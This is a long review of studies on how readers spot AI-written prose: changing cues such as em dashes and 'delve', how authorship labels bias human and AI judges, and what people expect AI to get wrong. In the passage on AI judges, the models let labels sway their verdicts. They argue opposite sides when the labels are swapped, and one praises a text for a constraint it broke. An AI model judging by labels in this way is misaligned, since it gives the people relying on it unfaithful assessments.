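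Desai and colleagues had two current models that are good at recognising AI writing explain their verdicts on 2,432 documents, and sorted the reasons into 119 features of prose and 132 features of ideas. The models took it as a sign of a human author when facts were precise and connected, or when proposals fitted a particular situation. Similarly, "specific content" was the most common single reason that people gave for calling a profile human. But the catalogue of the models' reasons doesn't show how reliable each feature is.

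*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) argues that readers might also respond to something researchers haven't yet measured. In the experiment, 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot. Twelve saw a warning that AI-detection software would scan their work, and nine didn't. Then 251 judges compared the resulting 41 pieces in pairs, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that all the writers had access to the same chatbot.

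The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Yet the two groups' pieces looked similar in range of vocabulary, sentence length, use of pronouns and contractions, and the amount of text copied from the chatbot. Tabach concludes that the judges were responding to something these measurements don't capture.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported p-value of 0.0002 assumes that the 1,999 comparisons are independent, but each of the 41 pieces appeared in nearly 100 of them. Tabach acknowledges the problem and plans a stricter analysis. Single pieces won between 30% and 76% of their comparisons, so writers clearly differed in how human they seemed. If their average scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, dividing 21 such writers into groups of nine and twelve would typically shift the result about 4 points away from 50% by chance alone, which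 is as large as the reported effect.

The claim that the pieces didn't differ is also doubtful. Tabach compared the features by eye, without statistical tests, and groups with similar medians can still differ in a few unusual pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the warned group's share falls from 54.1% to 52.1%. Tabach describes the two pieces as having frequent contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varying length, which are all ordinary, measurable cues, so the judges may have recognised some human writing.

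### The same cues with 2026 models

A newer experiment used much longer texts and better models. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 avid readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English, about 8,000 words each. Each person read two openings, each in both a published translation and one by AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading both versions, they identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 cases, no better than chance. Eight of the 20 guesses they felt very or extremely confident about were wrong.

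The researchers sorted the reasons that readers gave, and some readers gave more than one:

| Reason for the guess | Right guesses that cited it (of 17) | Wrong guesses that cited it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sentence flow or grammar | 7 | 4 |
| Too literal a translation | 6 | 3 |
| Word choice | 8 | 9 |
| General beliefs about AI, such as a love of em dashes | 5 | 5 |
| Voice and emotional tone | 2 | 5 |

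The numbers are too small to rank the cues with confidence, but readers did somewhat better when they pointed to a definite fault in the text, such as a run-on sentence or a phrase that seemed to come straight from a dictionary. The cue that best separated right guesses from wrong ones was confusing scene and paragraph breaks. General beliefs about AI, such as the idea that it avoids swearing, did not help. Readers of the profiles had also been slightly more likely to take swear words as a sign of a human author, but swearing was not a reliable sign there either. Voice and tone seem to have been the worst guide, because several readers found the human translation flat or mechanical and took it for the machine's.

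Readers' own taste may have influenced their guesses more than any of these reasons. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they believed that the version they preferred was the human one, although in some cases the belief may have shaped the preference. They preferred the human translation 19 times, so always following taste would have given 19 correct guesses, compared with the 17 they made. In the other two comparisons, the reader preferred the human translation but took it for the AI one. One of these readers had noticed em dashes, and the other had noticed French sentence structure in a novel translated from French.

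## Where do these beliefs come from, and how fast do they go out of date?

Many beliefs about AI style, such as the association between em dashes and AI, began as accurate observations of a particular model, and people kept them after the models changed.

### Where people get their ideas

Some beliefs date from early versions of ChatGPT, which often mentioned the date of their last training update, apologised that "as an AI language model" they couldn't help, and finished with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion". *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, now lists all three habits under "historical indicators".

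Fiction may be another source, though the evidence is circumstantial. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, avoids contractions, and readers in Jakesch's experiments wrongly took contractions as a sign of a human writer. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so it can't be the source of that belief, but voice assistants or automated customer service could be.

People learn better from using chatbots themselves, because they know where the text came from. But they learn the habits of the models they use, and one of Russell's experts failed almost completely on text from a new model. Even specialists form impressions faster than anyone can test them. In *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) says that AI seems to overuse "genuinely", but adds that nobody has studied the word rigorously.

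Published lists pass such observations on to people who haven't made them. WikiProject AI Cleanup is a group of volunteers who have tracked AI text on Wikipedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Their guide groups overused words by period:

| Period | ChatGPT model | Examples | Words listed | Words left from the first list |
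|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament | 19 | 19 |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | crucial, fostering, showcasing | 12 | 7 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, highlighting | 4 | 1 |
| Mid-2026 onwards | GPT-6 | quietly, steady, dependable | 13 | 0 |

Someone who memorised the first list in 2023 would find none of its words on the latest one. The lists reflect what volunteers noticed on one website, and their dates are approximate. The volunteers also name signs they think don't work, including perfect grammar, "robotic" prose and formal prose in general.

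### How AI style differed from human prose

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured the style in detail. They collected 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage to continue in the same style, then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage.

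GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalisations, which are nouns like "development" made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. "Camaraderie" appeared at 162 times the human rate, and 23% of GPT-4o's outputs contained "tapestry". (Wikipedia's volunteers don't list "tapestry" for the GPT-4o period, perhaps because encyclopedia articles have less use for it or because contributors took it out.)

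The study also tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. A base model only continues text, and instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to follow requests. The base versions wrote much more like people than the tuned ones, and larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. So most of the recognisable style seems to come from instruction tuning, which a company can change from one version to the next. Raters' preferences may partly explain the style, but developers don't publish enough about their tuning to settle that.

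### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" was once good evidence of AI writing. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves" reached up to 28 times their expected frequency in biomedical abstracts, according to a research summary in *Who Accommodates Whom?*. In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked words that ChatGPT favours in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" started to decline in April 2024, within weeks of the warnings about them. "Significant", another of these words but one that looks less suspicious, kept rising.

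Other researchers attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, and that authors were probably avoiding words with a bad reputation. Measurements by Reinhart and colleagues support them. GPT-4o still used "intricate" at 119 times the human rate, so switching to it wouldn't have removed the word from abstracts. That figure comes from a mix of genres, though, so the rate in abstracts may differ.

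Students seem to have reacted later. Reinhart's running notes on the research, *LLM style*, describe a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The students handed in their reports before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 can't explain the decline.

Many other authors haven't stopped using these words. The same notes describe Siler's study of 7.3 million journal articles, in which "delve", "underscore", "meticulous" and similar words were still becoming more common as a group up to 2025, though publication delays may account for some of that. The words also increasingly appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the correlation between "delve" and "underscore" within papers rose from 0.018 in 2022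 to 0.311 in 2024. A cluster of these words is therefore better evidence of LLM use than a single "delve", at least in papers from those years.

### The em dash

The em dash was never a sign of AI in general. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on everyday topics in February and March 2026. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so one human writer used em dashes more often than GPT-4.1 did.

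Freeburg suggests that models' habit of using em dashes comes from Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which dashes mark lists and breaks. When told to write prose without Markdown, the models dropped almost all headings and bullet points, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because a model could have learned the same habit from edited books and magazines. The experiment does show that tuning affects em dash use, since a small Llama base model used a few and its instruction-tuned version used none.

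By 2025 the belief that em dashes were a sign of AI writing was widespread. In October, FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted the Wikipedia volunteers' guide, which then treated em dashes as a current sign. The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.1 would leave them out when users asked (Brewster, 2026). By summer 2026 only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than any other writer studied, according to an analysis in The Economist quoted by Gruber (2026). Wikipedia's volunteers now date the sign to "2022–September 2026".

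Readers were seeing more em dashes in published writing just as OpenAI was reducing them in its new models. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, checked the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2% contained an em dash. The share stayed at about 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. There was almost no such rise in acknowledgements and data statements, so a change in the website's software is an unlikely cause. Brewster found that em dashes were 5.7 times as common in top Substack essays in 2026 as before ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center found that their frequency on English-language webpages roughly doubled between 2023 and the start of 2026.

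Even in 2025, an em dash was weak evidence about any one preprint. If people's own habits had stayed the same, about a fifth of the discussion sections that had one would have had one anyway (4.2 out of 20.3).

People are already proposing conflicting replacements. The Economist's analysis recommends looking for long sentences with few commas. The Wikipedia guide describes GPT-6 as writing short sentences with more commas and full stops than before. Each could be right about a different model, but a reader who learned the first rule in July could have been misjudging GPT-6's output by the autumn.

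### How a cue stops working

A cue helps with attribution only if it is more common in AI text than in human text. Suppose a word appears in 40% of AI texts and 4% of human ones, a ratio of ten to one. That ratio can shrink in three ways:

- **Models change.** A new version uses the word in only 20% of its texts, and the ratio falls to five to one.
- **Users edit the cue out.** They delete the word from half of those texts before publishing them, leaving 10% and a ratio of 2.5 to one.
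- **Humans adopt it.** People pick up the word until it appears in 8% of their own texts, and the ratio is 1.25 to one.

The numbers are invented, but they show how three moderate changes can make a strong cue almost useless. Publicity can speed up the first two. Wikipedia's volunteers ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, partly because removing them could make AI text harder to find.

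Editing by users affects only what they publish. A rater who sees answers straight from a model also sees the words that users would have deleted, so a cue can keep working for raters after it has stopped working online. Even a direct instruction doesn't always remove a wording pattern. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four words it often used, it still used them, but less often.

Adoption by humans is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Language models and language change*, Trott distinguishes people who absorb a model's habits from people who publish more of its text, but both make the same words more common in writing. Pew Research Center counted 12 typical AI words per 10,000 on webpages at the start of 2023 and 26 at the start of 2026, but it can't tell how many of them a person chose.

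Speech is better evidence, since people in conversation don't usually read from a chatbot. The Wikipedia guide cites a 2024 study that found language models had a significant influence on spoken material such as conversational podcasts. *Who Accommodates Whom?* mentions evidence that using the models changes how people talk. Neither source estimates how much of the increase in writing comes from people's own changed habits.

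### Differences that have lasted

Some of the differences that Reinhart and colleagues found have shrunk or disappeared in newer versions of ChatGPT, as Reinhart told WHYY, in *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*. But models still differ from people in several ways that go beyond favourite words:

- **Fewer pronouns and more nouns.** In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns than those people wrote alone, and 14% more nouns. Models asked for only minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31–56%.
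- **Less varied wording.** *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models draw on a smaller stock of words and phrases than people do.
- **A recognisable style for each model.** *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six models to imitate particular reviewers. On a plot of the results, each model's reviews still formed a separate group, although this kind of plot can exaggerate such gaps.

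Software can still use such differences to identify AI text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models both as writers and as judges of who wrote a text. Texts by the newest models were generally harder to identify, but the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still averaged 99.2% accuracy. In their explanations, the judges associated structured, generic writing with AI, and specific details sometimes led them to mistake AI text for human writing.

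Further training can also reduce these differences. Reinhart's notes describe a study in which training a model further on real tweets made its tweets much more like human ones. This may be why first-person pronouns didn't help Jakesch's readers identify the AI profiles, which came from models trained on real profiles.

### Human writers under suspicion

Jenny Campbell, who is deaf and relied on writing to express herself as a child, told WHYY that Reddit users keep accusing her of being a chatbot. Her profile shows about a dozen such disputes in five months. The first followed a careful reply of about three paragraphs to someone asking about mental health. She has since stopped using em dashes and started adding mistakes on purpose.

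Such errors are common in experiments. Russell's non-experts mislabelled about half of the human articles they read. The Wikipedia guide cites a 2025 study of German theses in which people recognised 64% of the human-written texts and wrongly suspected the other 36%. Neither figure measures how often readers accuse anyone in ordinary life, where most people don't read to check whether a text is AI-written.

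The best-known figure on non-native writers comes from a 2023 test of AI detection software. Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers, and Rodriguez Louro reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Detectors have since improved in some settings, and the figure doesn't directly measure how human readers judge such writing.

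Readers' cues could also put the same people at risk. According to McGill University, some journalists suspect that chatbots picked up "delve" from workers in Africa who helped train them, because the word is more common in African English. If it is more common there, a reader who treats "delve" as a sign of AI will wrongly suspect African writers more often than others. Wikipedia's volunteers give a similar warning about writers who avoid repeating words, because older models did this but Italian schools often teach it too.

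Writers who change their style to escape suspicion can increase suspicion of those who don't. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) investigates how language changes when people avoid words that now sound like AI. If careful writers give up the em dash while some models keep using it, the mark becomes a more reliable sign of AI, and people who still use it look more suspicious.

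## How does suspecting AI authorship change a judgement of quality?

People often think less of a text, or of its author, once they believe an AI wrote it, even if the belief is wrong. That belief may come from a label or from how the text reads. Most experiments use labels, which are easier to control. But a label gives every reader the same information, whereas readers who judge for themselves rely on their own folk theories and suspect texts that happen to fit them.

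### The same passages under different labels

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how authorship labels affect judgements of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own version of 30 of these exercises, including a sonnet and a retelling in Cockney. For five exercises, 556 people then chose whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the intended style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

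Some judges saw no labels and some saw true ones. Others saw swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's passages to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. This is how often they chose GPT-4's version:

| Labels | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised people's preference for GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points, although the passages stayed the same. Haverals and Martin report this as a Cohen's h of 0.28. Cohen's h is the difference between two proportions after each is converted to 2 × arcsin(√p), and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. True labels lowered preference for GPT-4's version by 7.5 points compared with no labels. The swap's effect was about twice as large because it removed the AI label from one passage and put it on the other.

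Some of the effect on people may also come from respect for a famous writer, since the label for human-written text named Queneau. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on the AI judges.

Labels influenced people less when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose that version in 12 of 31 comparisons when it was labelled as GPT-4's, and in 6 of 33 when it was labelled as Queneau's. The numbers are too small to show that Queneau's name harmed it, but there is no sign that it helped.

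### AI judges and labels

The AI judges had a much stronger bias, with a gap of 34.3 points between true and swapped labels (h = 0.70). All 13 were more biased than the average person. GPT-4's version was supposed to avoid the letter "e" but didn't, yet the AI judges chose it in 11 of 38 runs under its true label and in 23 of 36 under Queneau's name. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter.

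In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 and explained their choices. Swapping the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Where a model discussed a formal rule both times, its argument switched sides in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they show how a model defends a verdict but may not show how it reached one. Haverals and Martin suspect that models learned the bias from human writing and from training on human preferences, but they didn't test this.

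Labels can affect AI judges even when no human author is involved. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's selections. The models wrote no prose, so their writing style couldn't reveal who had made a selection. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labelled "another language model" averaged about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so newer models than those in the Queneau study are still sensitive to labels.

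### The cost of admitting to AI use

Outside literature, the label usually comes from people disclosing that they used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell further when somebody else revealed their AI use.

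These experiments measured trust in a person or a firm. A client might think a designer lazy and still like the logo, so a loss of trust doesn't prove that people think the work is worse. AI labels also don't always reduce credibility. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that only some disclosures of AI use reduce trust in news.

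In one experiment, disclosure seems to have helped other texts more than it hurt the AI's. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in statistics or computing, most of them machine-learning researchers, to rate abstracts of research papers. The original authors had written some of the abstracts, a small open model had written others from the full paper, and the same model had edited the rest. Half of the participants knew which was which. These were the average trust scores, on a scale from −2 to 2:

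| Abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by a human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust even in the AI-written abstracts. But trust in those rose by only 0.03 points, while trust in the other two kinds rose by 0.40 and 0.55, so the AI-written abstracts went from most trusted to least trusted. With so few participants, the change of order could be due to chance.

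### Suspicion of texts that people wrote

The best evidence on suspicion comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), which predates the GPT-2 and GPT-3 experiments on cues. Participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles and rated how much they would trust the hosts, from 0 to 100. People had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants otherwise.

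In the first experiment, one group believed that the hosts had written all the profiles and another that an AI system had generated all of them. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64. In the second, participants were told that AI had generated some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that a profile came from AI, the less they trusted the host. Suspicion may have reduced trust, but readers who already distrusted a host may also have been quicker to suspect AI.

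The third experiment dealt with this problem. The researchers first had other readers rate 100 profiles, and picked the 15 that sounded most like AI and the 15 that sounded most human. They then randomly assigned 208 new participants to four groups, and each participant rated five profiles of each kind. The average ratings, worked out from the published regression, were:

| What participants believed | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | Difference |
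|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixture, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Mixture, with labels on the "AI" profiles | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Mixture, and participants guessed the author first | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

Participants who had no reason to think of AI trusted hosts with AI-sounding profiles slightly more. Participants who believed that AI wrote some of the profiles and people wrote the others trusted those same hosts less, although the profiles were identical. Because these beliefs were assigned at random, prior distrust of particular hosts can't explain the change. The change was small, 3 to 5 points out of 100, and in the group without labels it was statistically significant only after the analysis accounted for some participants giving higher ratings overall.

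Participants found the suspected profiles lacking in emotion or authenticity, but rarely complained that they were inaccurate. Some resented hosts for taking a shortcut, which one called "a bit lazy". Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, describes a blunter form of this complaint. The title stands for "AI; didn't read", and a blog post that popularised it asked, "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

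### Suspicion in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* looked for unprompted suspicion of AI authorship in 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers expressed such suspicion in 38 of the reviews (4.4%). The share was 13 of 37 in the Generative AI category and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, which ranged from American history to gardening.

Reviewers who suspected AI authorship complained much more about shallow content than other dissatisfied reviewers did (d = 0.90, a large difference). But they may have been disappointed first and then suspected AI as the explanation. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallowness, 13.0% of those for books in the AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. Someone who has just read about ChatGPT may think of that explanation sooner, or AI-written books may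 be more common in the AI categories.

The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't establish who wrote the books. At least two accusations were false, since they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Other reviewers had better grounds, such as odd pictures in a colouring book or an author nobody could trace. Seven of the 36 reviews that made a clear accusation gave no evidence.

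The study also can't show that suspicion lowers a book's rating, because it checked only critical reviews for suspicion. The book with the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars.

### Readers who don't think of AI

Suspicion can lower a rating only if it occurs to the reader. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from an imaginary person called Alex, such as a job application or a thank-you note to a friend. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity and intelligence. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, on which 0 is the average of all participants:

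| What participants learned | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email without AI | 0.39 |
| AI may or may not have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who learned nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word. Mentioning that Alex might have used AI lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.13, while certainty that Alex had used it lowered the score to −0.94. If an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain cases, the weight on AI is (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%.

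Zhu and Molnar consider these impressions too generous, because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot for messages in the previous two weeks. But someone who used a chatbot for one message in that time may have written all the others alone. The share of messages that AI writes could be well below 46%, so 19% isn't necessarily too low.

The emails date from late 2024, but readers were no more sceptical in the newer study by Joos and colleagues. In that study, 214 LinkedIn users rated posts, some in their original form and some reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model. Participants didn't know AI was involved. On a five-point scale, the reworked posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, which rules out a penalty much larger than a tenth of a point. When the researchers later asked who had written each post, participants were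 right 49% of the time and undecided 13% of the time.

Posts that sounded like AI lost little trust when nobody had raised the question of AI authorship. Participants most often recognised AI in posts to which a model had added a new idea, yet they had trusted these posts 0.23 points more than posts that a model had only refined. Participants who said they had considered whether posts sounded like AI tended to rate the reworked posts lower, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18), and they said this after the guessing task, which may have influenced their answers.

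### From readers to raters

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers normally knows that an AI wrote all of them. Suppose answer A deserves 7 points out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. A rater who deducts two points from anything by an AI will give them 5 and 4, so A still wins. But if only A sounds like AI, a rater who deducts two points for sounding like AI will give them 5 and 6, so B wins. A reward model trained on this comparison will learn to prefer B's style.

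A constant penalty can still do harm when a rater must accept or reject a single answer. If the pass mark is 6, both answers should pass, but the first rater would reject both, raising two false alarms.

The penalty may also be larger for good work than for bad. Earlier readers had found the hosts of half the profiles in the second Airbnb experiment very trustworthy, and the hosts of the other half untrustworthy. According to the published regression, participants who were certain of a human author rated the trustworthy hosts' profiles about 20 points higher than the others, while participants who were certain of AI rated them only about 12 points higher. The order stayed the same, but other impressions can reverse it more easily when the gap is smaller.

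It isn't clear that raters penalise an AI-sounding style. The third Airbnb experiment shows that such a penalty can reverse a ranking, but only among people who believed that humans had written some of the profiles. Raters who know that everything comes from AI are more like the people in the first experiment who believed that AI had written every profile. They gave each of the ten profiles almost the same rating as people who believed the hosts had written them. If an AI-sounding style had reduced their trust, ratings should have fallen more for some profiles than for others, although the researchers hadn't chosen the ten to differ in how much they sounded like AI. Raters also have little reason to complain about laziness if they never expected a person to write the answer. None of these experiments had people choose between two answers that they knew were AI-written, so a style penalty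 among raters remains a plausible guess.

Evaluators who compare a model's answers with a human expert's are much more like the Airbnb readers. Blind rating would hide the labels, but they could still suspect AI from the style. A rater with no belief about who wrote an answer might also mark it down because its phrasing is tiresome, which would change the ranking in the same way.

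## What kinds of failure do people expect from AI?

Most people expect AI to get some facts wrong. They are worse at predicting which questions it will get wrong, partly because they assume that what is easy for a person is easy for an AI.

### What people say goes wrong

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users gave similar answers. A majority expected each of five listed kinds of mistake at least sometimes: wrong facts, invented things, claims that experts would dispute, ignored instructions, and typos or bad grammar. Wrong facts and disputed claims ranked highest, with 21% expecting each often.

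11% of respondents said typos and bad grammar occur "often", 43% said "sometimes" and 30% said "never". For chatbot prose, "never" is closer to the truth. Grammarly, for example, found no errors in the original ChatGPT texts that Lebrun and colleagues used. But the survey had told respondents that generative AI also makes images and videos, so some may have been thinking of garbled lettering in pictures.

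*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) examined 516 Reddit posts and comments, mostly from forums about images and video, that contained the phrase "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-effort AI content. Users pointed to merged bodies, distorted faces, garbled lettering (a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit"), and characters who changed location without explanation. Some also complained of false claims, such as invented celebrity deaths. The sample can't show how often people overlook faults, because people only complain about faults they notice.

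People also think first of visible faults when nobody gives them a list of possible faults. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Half of the participants read only what the user wanted, such as a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and said what could go wrong. About 28% of their answers mentioned poor output, such as robotic prose, and 27% mentioned made-up information. Hardly any mentioned how developers collect data, or people using the chatbot to do harm. However, most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have made participants less likely to think of malicious use.

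The other half also read what went wrong and rated how likely it was. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays thought it very likely, but only one person thought a chatbot was very likely to answer a request for a summary with gibberish. Each scenario had only about 20 readers, and 93% of the participants had used generative AI, far more than in the general population. Still, these users seem to know that obvious breakdowns are rare.

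Some people check AI output only when something seems wrong. Among the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 11% said they did so when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The real share may be higher than 11%, because these people mentioned the habit without being asked about it. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach fails when the output contains only errors that the reader can't spot, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors.

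### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test an AI system on every question, so people guess what it can do from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guesswork the human generalization function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer the second question correctly.

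To measure the function, the researchers asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds.

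BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, could predict from the text of two questions whether people would change their estimate. Its AUC score was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones (46% against 32%). If a model failed a simple question about colour, people would probably expect less of it on a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer about colour would make little difference.

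Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a more capable model can give worse results. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can also do single-variable calculus.

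Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. A gets only the arithmetic questions and answers all 100 correctly. B gets all 300 and answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100c. B is better if c is below 1, and A is better if c is above 1. A bookkeeper might accept B's errors in a rough estimate but would not accept them in a tax return.

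By the same reasoning, handing over a question is worthwhile only if the chance of a right answer is above c/(1 + c), where c is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. That threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit, and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. A model scores higher when people are confident in its right answers and doubt its wrong ones, and the wrong answers get more weight as errors become more serious. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, scored worst (0.466). At 99% the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

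That reversal is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The gap is tiny, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and BERT's predictions stood in for real people's beliefs. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people would have given any of these models' wrong answers a roughly 60% chance of being right. It is safer to conclude that people would have doubted GPT-4's errors no more than those of much weaker models.

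The study also gives real cases of misplaced confidence in Meta's Llama 2. The model answered an economics question correctly but failed a basic sum. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football team, then failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second right.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

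In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that such mistakes come from "human projection". People assume that there is one scale of difficulty, so whoever solves a hard problem should also solve the easy ones. This assumption works fairly well for human students, but it can fail for an AI if the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

The researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured difficulty as the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and how hard people found a problem had no clear relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants, who earned more for accurate predictions, guessed how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10 points of added difficulty, they lowered their estimate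 by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They were right to lower it less for ChatGPT, but on these problems they should hardly have lowered it at all.

They also drew stronger conclusions from surprising results. Their confidence in ChatGPT fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

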